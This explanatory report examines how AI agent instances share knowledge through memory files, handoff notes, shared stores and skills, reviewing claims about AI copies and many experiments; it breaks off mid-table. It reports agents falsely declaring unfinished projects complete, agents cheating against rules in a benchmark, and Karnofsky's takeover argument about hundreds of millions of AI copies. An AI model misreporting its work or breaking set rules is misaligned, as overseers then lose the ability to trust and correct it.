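# Shared Memory Stores and Skill Libraries as Knowledge Transfer Among AI Agent Instances

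## The claim that AI copies share experience, and how to test it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can open files, run programs, send messages and work on a task for minutes or hours without a person typing each step. Companies usually run more than one agent, and may run thousands at once on the same model, some answering customers and others repairing software. Each agent comes across facts that the model did not contain, such as that one project's tests fail unless a certain database is running, or that a customer writes dates in the wrong order. Shared memory stores and skill libraries let an agent or a person write down such a fact so that other agents can read it.

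An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own task. All instances of a model have the same *weights*, the billions or trillions of numbers that are set in training and don't change in ordinary use. Instances differ in their *context*, the text an instance has available while it works, which consists of its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its actions. A context has a limited length and is lost at the end of the *session* (one continuous run, starting from an empty context) unless the *harness* saves it. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools and files and decides what enters its context. An instance's *trajectory* is the full record of what it did and observed on one task.

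People made claims about what AI copies could teach each other well before agents of this kind existed, and those claims are much bolder than a text file would lead anyone to expect.

### Who makes the claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this claim in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes the passage in full. He listed five advantages that digital minds would have because they are software: they are easy to edit, they are easy to duplicate, a "copy clan" with a single goal avoids the quarrels of human groups, programmers can add new modules and algorithms, and digital minds can share memories by swapping data files. A billion copies of a program could synchronize their databases from time to time, so that every copy would know what any of them had learned in the previous hour. People tend to forget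 his condition that direct transfer needs a standardized format. It therefore would not work between every pair of machine minds, and it would not work at all among the first simulations of individual human brains.

Shortly after leaving Google in May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told a conference, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton said people can't do that. If he has learned a lot of quantum mechanics and wants someone else to know it, teaching them is a long and painful process for them both.

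The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the most extravagant version of the claim in his essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, which Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* excerpted in January 2025. He imagines a firm whose workers and managers are all AIs and which can "instantly propagate ideas across the organization" without losing anything. A central AI sends out specialized copies of itself and reabsorbs what they have learned through written summaries, exchanges of the model's internal numerical states, or targeted changes to the weights. Patel said that he was writing about future systems able to do basically anything a human can, and that he was "25% sure" of the picture. In a footnote, he added that it might be better to keep AIs communicating in discrete symbols, because having to compress a thought is part of what turns it into an insight.

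By June 2025, Patel was more sober about the systems he had. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he described writing an essay with a language model that began to make good suggestions after he corrected a few paragraphs, then lost all of that understanding when the session ended. He still expected copies to "amalgamate their learnings", but only after somebody solves continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning while in use.

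### Why it matters how well copies share

Much of the interest in the claim comes from how many copies could run at once. Holden Karnofsky estimated the number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. Suppose that a human-level system takes about 10^30 computing operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The hardware that trained it could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, before the copies earn any money to rent more hardware. Karnofsky concluded that such a population could defeat humanity if it sought to, even though no copy was smarter than a person. He later called this an AI "population explosion" in the interview by Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*. In *The Adolescence of Technology*,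 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects the computer clusters of about 2027 to be able to run millions of instances of one model, each absorbing information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Karnofsky's argument depends on the number of AIs, their human-level skill and their ability to coordinate, for which he thought email between them would be enough. It does not depend on shared learning, but shared learning affects how much the 300 million AIs gain from a year of work. Without it, each has at most one year of experience, much of it duplicated by others, and whatever it discovers in a session is lost when the session ends. If they share perfectly, which no human organization has come close to doing, each can draw on 300 million years of work.

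There is reason to think the difference matters a lot. In his essay on automated firms, Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that some societies are more inventive than others largely because information moves through them more freely. On that view, a vast population whose members cannot pass on what they learn is much less formidable than its size would lead one to expect. But even perfect sharing must have a ceiling. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) considered AI consultants who bring everything they learn back to one "hive mind". The first thousand would each learn a great deal on the job and the next thousand less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. So 300 million years of pooled experience is worth far less than 300 million times the value of one year.

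### What Hinton was describing

Hinton's explanations of his sentence, which have barely changed since, describe how a developer trains a model on many computers at once, although the sentence itself sounds like a remark about chatbots talking to customers. In the abstract of his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, thousands of identical agents look at thousands of different datasets and share what they have learned "by averaging their weight changes".

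In its simplest form the procedure goes like this. K copies start with the same weights, w. Each copy reads a different batch of data, and the training program compares its outputs with the desired ones. From the error the program computes a gradient, which is a list, with one entry for every weight, of how a small change in that weight would raise or lower the error. Call the lists g₁ to g_K. The computers exchange them, take the average, and change every copy by the same step:

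w_new = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Since all the copies started with the same weights and changed them by the same amount, they are identical again, without any copy having to explain to the others what it learned. Each now has the weights that a single copy would have reached by processing all K batches in one step.

In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton put a sentence of human speech at around 100 bits, whereas copies with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits by averaging. Even one trillion bits would equal ten billion sentences per exchange. The website's summary says that AI systems share knowledge "instantaneously", but Hinton spoke of sharing efficiently. He gave the same account in a June 2026 podcast interview, which Kantrowitz (2026) introduced in *Nobel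 Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. In the extract in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that each copy works out how its own weights should change, and then all the copies change their weights by the average of those changes.

Averaging counts every copy's gradient equally, so if only one copy in a thousand processes a surprising fact, averaging reduces that fact's effect on the weights to a thousandth. The developer can increase the step size, but that also increases the effect of every other copy's gradient. A lesson that appears in many batches is learned easily, but one that appears once may barely change the weights. So even during training, it is not quite true that all the copies share whatever one learns. The number of bits exchanged also doesn't measure the knowledge shared, since much of any one gradient is noise or repeats the others.

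### What deployed agents have instead

The averaging stops once the model is deployed. The developer fixes the weights at release, and every instance uses the same weights until the next release. One practical reason is that computing a gradient requires a desired output for comparison, which ordinary work rarely provides. Another is that an update based on one customer's files could expose that customer's secrets to everyone else. Hinton considers the fixed weights a deficiency. Workday, a software company, quotes him from one of its own events as saying that today's models lack "fast weights", connections that adapt while the model is in use.

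A developer may put experience back into weights by training its next model on trajectories from the current one, but the lessons then arrive only with the new release. A few companies want to do this sooner. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* presents Engram, a start-up whose founders intend to build a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. Most agents, according to Pathways AI, currently learn on the job through a harness that assembles large collections of text files and inserts pieces of them into the context at what is meant to be the right moment.

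Deployed agents are digital and identical, like the models in Hinton's comparison, but they exchange sentences, as people do. At his estimate of 100 bits per sentence, a memory file of 200 sentences holds 20,000 bits, while a single averaging step shares a trillion or more. Agents still have some advantages over people. A harness can copy a file to a million instances almost as quickly as to one. Two instances with the same weights are also likely to interpret the same words in much the same way, which a teacher can't count on with a pupil. Agents can also pass on code. A script that converts a customer's dates works for any instance that runs it, even one that couldn't have written it.

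Bostrom's version fits these agents better than Hinton's because he wrote about databases rather than weights, and plain text works tolerably well as his standardized format. But synchronizing databases, which is a solved problem, doesn't ensure that the copies know what is in them. Access to a million entries through its harness doesn't mean an instance has read any of them, and only a small part would fit into its context. Whether reading can ever replace training is disputed. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel doubted that agents confined to writing text files from session to session can do whole jobs, while *When Memories Get Good* predicts that written memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

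Four channels carry most of the text and code. A *memory file* contains instructions or facts that the harness loads into the context when a session starts; coding agents commonly look for one called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. A *handoff note* records the state of an unfinished task so that another instance can continue it. A *shared store* holds entries that several instances can write to and search. A *skill* is a folder of instructions for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts and reference material, which an agent opens when it needs it. Developers call nearly all of this "memory", but AAIF's *Agent memory*, a survey from an industry foundation for agent software, points out that these kinds of memory solve different problems and fail in different ways.

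### Five tests

"Sharing experience" can mean several things, and one can happen without the others. We can see this by following one lesson, such as an instance's discovery that the tests fail unless a certain database is running.

1. *How soon is the lesson available?* Not before somebody writes it down. If the instance does so at the end of a four-hour session, its colleagues spend those four hours without it, and an instance that loaded its memory file this morning will ordinarily not see this afternoon's change until its next session.
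2. *How many instances does it reach?* Every entry has a scope, the set of tasks, projects or users for which it is valid or visible. A note in one user's private folder helps that user's agents and nobody else's, although ten other teams may be struggling with the same database.
3. *Do they find it and follow it?* An instance may search for "test failure" when the entry speaks of "database setup". It may also have the entry in its context and go on as if it were not there.
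4. *Is it right?* The instance may have misread the cause, or the project may have changed databases since. AAIF makes the point that a system can retrieve exactly what it stored and still act on information that is no longer current.
5. *Do results improve?* This is what anyone paying for the agents wants to know, and a recall test does not settle it. An instance can repeat the lesson word for word and complete no more tasks than before.

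Weight averaging does very well on speed, reach and uptake because every copy gets the lesson at each training step and has nothing to search for. It does not ensure correctness, since it spreads errors in the training data as thoroughly as facts. Hinton's sentence is only about speed, reach and uptake, and the claims by Bostrom and Patel largely are too. That focus is understandable when considering what digital minds could do in principle, but it is a poor guide to whether a given memory system is worth using.

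### Gain, regression and the net change

The last test needs some arithmetic, because memory can do harm as well as good. Suppose a model solves a share p of some set of tasks without memory. Give it memory and run the same tasks again. The *gain*, G, is the share of the previously failed tasks that it now solves. The *regression*, R, is the share of the previously solved tasks that it now fails, perhaps because an entry misled it or because irrelevant notes crowded its context. The success rate with memory is then p(1 − R) + (1 − p)G. Subtracting p gives

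net change = (1 − p)G − pR

If G = 20% and R = 5%, memory turns one failure in five into a success and one success in twenty into a failure, which seems clearly worthwhile. These figures are only illustrative, though at least one experiment has measured both quantities.

| Success without memory (p) | Newly solved | Newly failed | Net change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 1 | +15 |
| 50% | 10 | 2.5 | +7.5 |
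| 80% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 95% | 1 | 4.75 | −3.75 |

At p = 50%, the memory gives a net benefit. At 80% the benefit is gone, even though the memory's gain (G) and regression (R) rates are the same, because there are now four times as many successes to spoil as failures to rescue. The break-even point is p = G/(G + R), and any model above it does better without the memory. For a model that already solves 95% of its tasks, a gain of 20% outweighs the regression only if the regression stays below about 1%.

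So if G and R stay constant, a model gains less from the same memory as it improves, and eventually performs worse with it. Results from last year's model don't show whether a library helps this year's, so the library should be retested at each model release. The same pattern holds across tasks for a single model, with notes having the worst net effect on tasks the model nearly always gets right without them.

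G and R may not stay constant as models improve. A stronger model may be better at disregarding notes that don't apply, which lowers R. *When Memories Get Good* gives a small example in which Claude ignored an irrelevant note about an apple, while Kimi K2.5, another company's model, always found a way to bring it up. G could move in either direction. The tasks that defeat a strong model may simply be hard, in which case no note will help. But they may instead depend on a local fact that the model can't work out by reasoning, such as the order in which a customer writes the day and month, and a one-line note would fix those. Patel thinks people underrate how much of most jobs consists of such company-specific knowledge. If he is right, G may well rise as models improve, and memory could keep its value for longer than the table suggests.

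Language models do not give the same result every time, so a test can show both gain (G) and regression (R) even when memory has no effect. Suppose a model has an even chance of succeeding at each task in a set, and is run twice without memory. On average, half of the tasks it failed the first time will succeed the second time, and half of those it passed will fail, which looks like a 50% gain and a 50% regression. The net change is zero, but G and R taken separately mean little unless the experimenter also repeats the run without memory and compares the results.

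When failures are easy to detect, as with a program that either passes its tests or doesn't, a harness can avoid most of the regression by trying each task without memory first and opening the store only after a failure. With G at 20% and p at 80%, this raises the net change from zero to a gain of four points, but one task in five needs a second attempt.

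## Instruction and memory files read at the start of a session

The memory file is the simplest of the four channels. A person or an agent writes it and saves it in the top folder of a *repository*, the collection of files and past changes that makes up a software project. The harness copies the file's text into the context before each new task, so every instance that starts on the same version of the project begins with the same text and doesn't have to search for it.

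Instruction files have a good deal of authority because of how they reach the model. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, found that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both put the file into a user message, which normally carries a person's request. Claude Code also adds a preamble stating that these instructions override the model's default behaviour. The project's code reaches the model later, as the output of a tool that opens files. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions, because otherwise an agent could obey instructions on any web page it read. A line in the file therefore works as a command even when it only describes the code. In Xu and Wu's tests of two recent models, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, 90% of the agents' choices followed the file even though the code had since changed.

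Harnesses differ in which files they load and when. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how Google's Gemini CLI merges files from three levels, one of which covers all of a user's projects. Mistral Vibe and OpenCode load the files in subfolders only when the agent opens something there, which keeps the context small in a large project.

An automatic memory file is one that the agent itself adds to as it works, for later sessions to read. Gemini CLI keeps a private index called MEMORY.md for each project, and Claude Code also has an automatic memory, which Xu and Wu switched off for their experiment. These files are closer than hand-written ones to instances teaching each other, because the text comes from an instance's own work. But a private file isn't shared with a colleague's agents, and the experiments described below all tested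 project files instead.

### What people put in the files

Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, looked for these files in 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md, a CLAUDE.md or both, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. Most projects with both keep the text in one file and a pointer to it in the other. This became less necessary on 18 September 2026, when Claude Code began to read AGENTS.md.

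The median project gives its agents 818 words in these files. On average, 53% of the statements are rules, 30% are descriptions, and the rest are references, such as commands and pointers to other documents. A language model classified the statements, and a human reviewer agreed with its labels for rules and descriptions in just over 80% of cases. Agents write some of this text themselves. In 42% of the projects, at least one change to the files carries a coding agent's signature, and the true share is probably higher because not every tool leaves one.

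Here is an invented file for a small billing program, with its lines sorted into overviews, commands, conventions and facts.

| Line in the file | Kind | How an instance would learn it without the file |
|---|---|---|
| This program turns orders into invoices and emails them. | Overview | From the README |
| `api/` holds the web pages and `core/` the pricing rules. | Overview | By listing the folders |
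| Start the database with `make db` before you run the tests. | Command | From a failed test run and some guessing |
| Store money in whole cents. | Convention | From the existing code, if it opens the right file |
| Don't edit `legacy/`. Another team owns it. | Convention | Probably not at all |
| The full test suite takes 25 minutes. | Fact | By waiting 25 minutes |
| Customer 4417 writes dates with the month first. | Fact | Probably not at all |

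An instance could work out most of the file's contents on its own, so those lines only save it work. But the code doesn't show who owns `legacy/` or how customer 4417 writes dates.

### The ETH Zurich study

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured how such files affect an agent's success. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection of real problems from 11 popular Python projects. None of those projects had a memory file, so the researchers also built a set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers did keep one. In each task, the agent gets a description of a bug or missing feature and the project as it stood before the developers dealt with it. The agent succeeds if the project passes every test after the agent's changes.

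The three conditions were no file, a file the agent had generated with the command its maker recommends, and, for the 138 new tasks only, the developers' own file. Four agents each tried every task once per condition: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder, a much smaller model. The results on the 138 tasks follow.

| Model | Success, no file | Generated file | Developers' file | Cost per task, no file | Generated file | Developers' file |
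|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

Averaged over the four models, generated files lowered the success rate by 2 points on these tasks and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes is statistically significant. If the developers' files had no effect, chance would still produce a change that large in about one such experiment in five. The developers' files beat the generated ones by about 4 points, a difference that is barely significant. Gloaguen and colleagues report this difference as 7%, measured relative to the success rate with generated files.

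The nonsignificant result for developers' files doesn't show that they have no effect. Based on the p-value, the data are compatible with anything from about one point of harm to six points of benefit, and six points would be well worth having. The effect on costs is much clearer. A generated file raised them by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and a developers' file raised them by about 19%, as the agents took between two and four more steps per task.

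The weakest model gained eight points from the developers' files and the strongest lost three. This pattern would appear if the files fixed a constant share of the tasks a model otherwise fails and broke a constant share of those it otherwise solves. But each success rate in the table has a standard error of about four points, so the pattern may be luck. The four models are also old, all from 2025, and Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI the GPT-6 series.

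### Why the agents followed the files and solved no more tasks

The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With a file, they also ran more tests, searched more and read more. GPT-5.2 produced 22% more reasoning text on SWE-bench Lite with a generated file. The extra work cost money and seldom turned a wrong solution into a right one. Removing the testing instructions from the generated files cut GPT-5.2's costs by 16% on SWE-bench Lite and 21% on the new tasks, with no significant change in its success rate.

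The overviews failed for a different reason. Three of the four models put a description of the project's structure into nearly every file they generated, and eight of the twelve files written by developers have one. To test whether these descriptions helped agents find the right code sooner, the researchers counted the steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the developers' own solution had changed. The overviews did not meaningfully reduce that number, and for GPT-5.1 mini it rose. That model searched for the memory file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its context.

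An agent can list the folders and open the README in a few steps, so an overview mostly repeats what the agent would find anyway. To check this, Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation from the projects and ran three of the agents again. The generated files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. So a project without documentation may well benefit from a generated file, though a README would presumably help as much.

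### Why other experiments disagree

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that the files reduced an agent's running time and output instead of increasing them. They had Codex, with a version of GPT-5.2, redo 124 small changes from 10 projects, with and without the project's own AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell 28.6%, from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median amount of text the model wrote fell 16.6%. They did not measure whether the changes worked, but they inspected 50 of them by hand to make sure that the agent had made a serious attempt.

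Differences in the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of at most 100 lines, and only files that covered both the project's structure and its conventions. In a job of a minute or two, an agent may spend much of its time finding its way around the project, and one good line in the file can save most of that time. A longer job gives the agent more opportunity for the extra testing and searching that the ETH researchers observed. This is a guess, since neither study varied task length. Time and the amount of text written are also different measures from money, and the median number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) was about 1% higher with the file.

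A third experiment found almost no difference. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17 tasks from three Python projects, in 288 scored runs. The agents had no context file, the whole file in every session, or pages they could open as needed. Claude solved 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its tasks in these conditions, and Codex solved 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. With so few tasks, the experiment had more than a 40% chance of missing even a 30-point effect, so the averages add little to the ETH result.

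Khatri's findings on the near misses are more informative. One task required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after the login had failed. In another, the agent built an entire compiler optimization but made a mistake in it. A file about the project would not have prevented either error, because the agents lacked skill rather than information.

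In one project, the file did change how Claude worked. It included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per task without the file and 2.4 times with it, which cut the average task time from 45 minutes to 34. These results come from five tasks and could be chance, but it makes sense that such a warning would help when a description of the folders doesn't.

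*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), the newest comparison, tested a one-page rules file on four current agents. The file added about three cents to the cost of a task in Claude Code. It changed three agents' scores on hidden tests by less than 2.5 points, but cut Codex's pass rate from 99.0% to 67.7% because Codex followed a rule that clashed with the tasks. Codex's pass rate was already so high without the file that no file could have raised it much.

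How the file is made also matters. In the ETH study, an agent wrote the generated files after reading the project but before doing any work there, so they contained no experience. Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, built files from failures. A model invents ten practice bugs for a project, tries to fix each one, judges the attempts, and adds lines to the file to prevent the mistakes it made. It repeats this for three to five rounds. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small model, solved 25.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a file, 28.3% with a general file and 33.0% with the refined one.

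This is the clearest gain in success in any of these experiments, and it comes from the file that most resembles a record of experience. With the refined file, the model delivered a testable fix much more often, but the fixes were no better. About 59% of testable fixes were right in every condition. The experiment gave the model an unusually short context of 16,000 tokens, which a few mistaken steps can fill, so an agent with more room would probably gain less. When Shepard and Albrecht gave a file tuned for one model to a different one, it disrupted the second model's work, which is a reason to be careful about sharing such files beyond instances with the same weights.

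### What it costs to load a file into every session

With a generated file, Sonnet 4.5's cost on the 138 tasks rose from $1.15 to $1.33 per task. The cost per solved task rose more steeply, from $1.57 to $2.04, because the model also solved fewer tasks, though part of that drop may be chance.

Very little of the $1,800 goes on reading the file. In the runs by Lulla and colleagues, the file added only about 4,000 tokens to a median input of 117,000, and the ETH researchers found no relation between a file's length and the cost of a task. The company mostly pays for the additional work that the instructions cause. The $1,800 is also small compared with wages. It comes to $18 per hundred tasks, so a file that saved one task in a hundred from failure would pay for itself if a failed task takes up more than about a quarter of an hour of a developer's time. On average, however, the generated files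 saved none.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions in a file more than triples over its lifetime, with the median file ending up with 39. Adding a line is easy, but deleting one safely requires knowing why it is there, and Zarzycki found that 74% of instructions come without a reason. Models follow instructions less reliably as the number grows, so useless lines make them less likely to follow the useful ones. Chakrabarti suggests writing the reason for each instruction beside it, in a comment that maintainers can read but that is kept out of the working agent's context. In a small trial on real projects, maintainers with such comments pruned their files, and agents then followed the instructions 17.7% better.

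### When a file pays

A file is useful when it contains something that agents need and could not have inferred from the project. In the invented file, the lines about `legacy/` and customer 4417 clearly meet this test. The command that starts the database spares every new instance a failed test run, and the length of the test suite is the kind of fact that seems to have saved Claude time in Khatri's experiment. Both overview lines can be cut. The rule about whole cents is harder to judge. The existing code already follows it, but an instance that opened the wrong file could miss it and get every invoice slightly wrong.

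Gloaguen and colleagues similarly recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting hand-written ones to requirements that are not in the README. Their success rates may understate the value of including such requirements, because the tests only check whether the software works. A change can pass every test and still break a project's naming rules or edit a folder that belongs to another team, and a reviewer then has to send it back. An agent that has read the rules and follows them saves the reviewer that work.

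A rule that matters in one task out of fifty doesn't belong in a file that the harness loads for all fifty. It fits better in a skill, which an agent would load only for tasks that need it.

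## Handoff notes between successive and parallel instances

A handoff note covers a single unfinished task, unlike a memory file, and agents need one when a job produces more text than fits in a context window. For example, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that an agent uses several hundred thousand tokens on average to rebuild a program from scratch.

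Most harnesses respond with *compaction*. Typically when the context reaches 90 to 95% of its limit, the harness has the model summarize the work so far, deletes the old text and lets the model continue from the summary. This cuts the context by 90 to 99%, but *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) warns that the summary's length and content can vary between attempts. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that waits for the limit spends many steps working among outdated text. Compacting at fixed intervals instead may interrupt a subtask and delete something the agent still needs.

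The alternative is a *context reset*, in which the outgoing instance writes a handoff note to a file and stops, and a new instance starts with an empty context and reads the file. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that it had needed resets with Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too early as its context filled. Opus 4.5 largely didn't do this, so the company went back to compaction. Either way, the model continues from a short text about the earlier work and the files on disk.

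Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025), the company's account of its own system, describes the best-known set of such files. A first instance turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a table of features that records whether each one passes its tests, a progress log, a setup script and a code repository (AI Engineer, 2026). The table can have more than 200 entries, according to Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*. Each later instance reads the log and the version history, picks one feature, builds it, tests it, saves the change and updates the log.

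Anthropic designed this after its agents had tried to build whole programs at once and run out of context halfway, leaving the next instance to guess what had happened. Agents had also declared unfinished projects complete, which is harder to do with a list of failing features in the context.

### One task in three sessions

Suppose the invented billing program from the previous section needs a feature that lets customers pay an invoice in instalments, and adding it takes three sessions.

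| Session | Work done | Handoff note | What the note omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Splits invoices. Rounding each third of €100 gives a total of €99.99, so the instance adds the missing cent to the last instalment. | "Instalments work, all tests pass. Next: emails." | The failed rounding. The reason for choosing the last instalment, which is that the accounting export in `legacy/` stores one regular amount and one final amount. A doubt about refunds, which the instance never checked. |
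| 2 | Writes the emails. Moves the odd cent to the first instalment because this looks tidier. | "Emails done, odd cent now on first instalment. Next: refunds." | That the instance never ran the export, and that it moved the cent for looks alone. |
| 3 | Adds refunds and runs the whole program. The export rejects the €100 invoice. The instance reads the code in `legacy/`, moves the cent back and fixes a bug in refunds. | "Finished. Only the last instalment may differ. I added a test for this." | Two attempts at refunds that didn't work. |

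None of these notes is false. The third instance can see from the version history that the cent moved, but not why it was originally on the last instalment. One more sentence in the first note would probably have prevented the detour. A test of the export would have prevented it even if nobody had read the note, because the second instance's change would have failed the test immediately.

### Notes compared with the full record

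KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured the effect of such omissions. They interrupted an agent at set moments in 75 software tasks, such as after its first edit or first test result, which left 181 unfinished projects. A successor took over each project under four conditions: with the files alone, or with the files plus the full record of the predecessor's actions, a free-form summary, or a structured note. The structured note had fixed fields for test results, remaining doubts and the recommended next step. In the runs below, predecessor and successor were both instances of Qwen3.6-27B.

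| What the successor received | Tasks solved | Median number of actions and results | Median tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 | 1,630,000 |
| Files and full record | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
| Files and summary | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
| Files and structured note | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |

Giving the successor any account of the earlier work cut its effort by about half, not counting the effort of writing the notes. Success rates changed much less, and only the full record's gain of six points is statistically significant. But the notes came close to that gain with an opening message about a ninth as long.

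The history helped most when the predecessor had already seen a test fail and changed the code in response. Success then rose from 35.5% with the files alone to between 45% and 48%, though in only 31 projects. The gain was probably largest here because the files contain the change but not the failure that prompted it. In another 61 projects, the code was already correct and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. Successors broke it seven times with the files alone and three times with a structured note.

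A note can also mislead by being vague. In one task, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor that read it failed, while those given the summary or the full record succeeded. KC and Budathoki told every successor to treat the notes as evidence to verify, but some still trusted a wrong interpretation.

In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave six models 739 synthetic tasks to continue, and the complete history again produced the best results for all six. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 57.9% of tasks with the complete history, 52.1% with a structured note, and 44.7% with an extract of the same length as the note from the end of the history. GPT-4.1, a much older model, wrote the notes, so notes from a better model might well narrow the gap with the complete history.

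A weaker model's record, however, can hinder a stronger model that takes over its work. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had Opus 4.7 take over software tasks from Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model. Opus solved 69.2% of them with Haiku's full record and 72.4% with only the files Haiku had edited. Working alone from the start, it solved 79.2%, at less than half the cost of continuing from the full record. With a pair of GPT models, the success rates followed the same order, at 67.5%, 79.7% and 83.7%, but continuing from the full record cost less than using the stronger model alone. When the cheaper model took over from the stronger one, removing the record lowered success by about five points in both families. Copies of one model are equally capable, so the Qwen result is the better guide for them, but a long record of confused work may still be worth discarding.

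### What successive summaries lose

A long task may need many summaries, each based on the one before, and even a single round can lose a lot of information. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Claude compressed 2,000 facts about drugs into about 3,000 characters, or about 1.5 characters per fact. Asked about 20 of the facts, Claude could answer for 40% and said the rest were gone instead of inventing answers.

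*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) measured the loss over three rounds, with new conversation added between them. After the third round, 36.8% of the tested content remained. Retention was highest for general knowledge, at 62.0%, compared with 36.3% for corrections to how the agent should work and 31.5% for facts about particular events.

Summaries can lose facts all at once. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) traced ten facts through 108 summaries, and 106 of them, including the first, contained none of the facts. The other two contained all ten because the agent had come across them again by accident during a search, but they were missing again one summary later. The model seems to have kept or dropped the facts together, perhaps because they had little to do with its current work.

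Rules are especially easy to lose. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. Although the harness's instructions for the summary explicitly called for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this rise may come from which models were still running by then, since GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary and Opus 4.6 only 0.51. The omissions don't explain the cheating, which began before the first summary.

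Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the users' statements about what to build, but 35.9% of their instructions on how to work and 36.8% of their instructions on what to leave alone. An instruction such as "Don't touch the payment module" may exist only in the conversation, whereas a half-built feature is visible in the code.

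*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) argues that such losses compound when each summary destroys its source, and that keeping the original text avoids this because the agent can look up what a summary left out. Salle and colleagues tested a version of this by saving the full history to a file and giving its location in the summary. Task scores did not improve on any benchmark, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent has little reason to search for a rule if nothing in its context suggests the rule existed. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) similarly points out that an agent can't detect a summary's errors from the summary alone.

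Summaries can add errors as well as omit facts. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 prompts that harnesses use for compaction and found that most call for decisions and next steps. Much of the reasoning that models wrote in response was not based on what the agent had observed, and in most failed runs the agent followed a specific entry in the summary. Deleting the unsupported entries made agents more reliable in all four settings tested.

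### Files and tests as a check on the notes

Despite this loss, the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in the study by Salle and colleagues barely depended on how often the harness compacted their contexts. The goals in these tests never changed and their work was saved on disk, so the agents could recover most of what they needed by reading their own files.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the contribution of the files from that of the summary. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped the agent partway through each, and had one of twelve models compress the history to a tenth of its length. The agent then continued with only as many further actions as the original run had needed. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across the twelve models, and 68.5% with summaries by Opus 5, the best of them.

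| Share of the original run completed | Start over, no summary | Keep the files, no summary | Keep the files, with summary |
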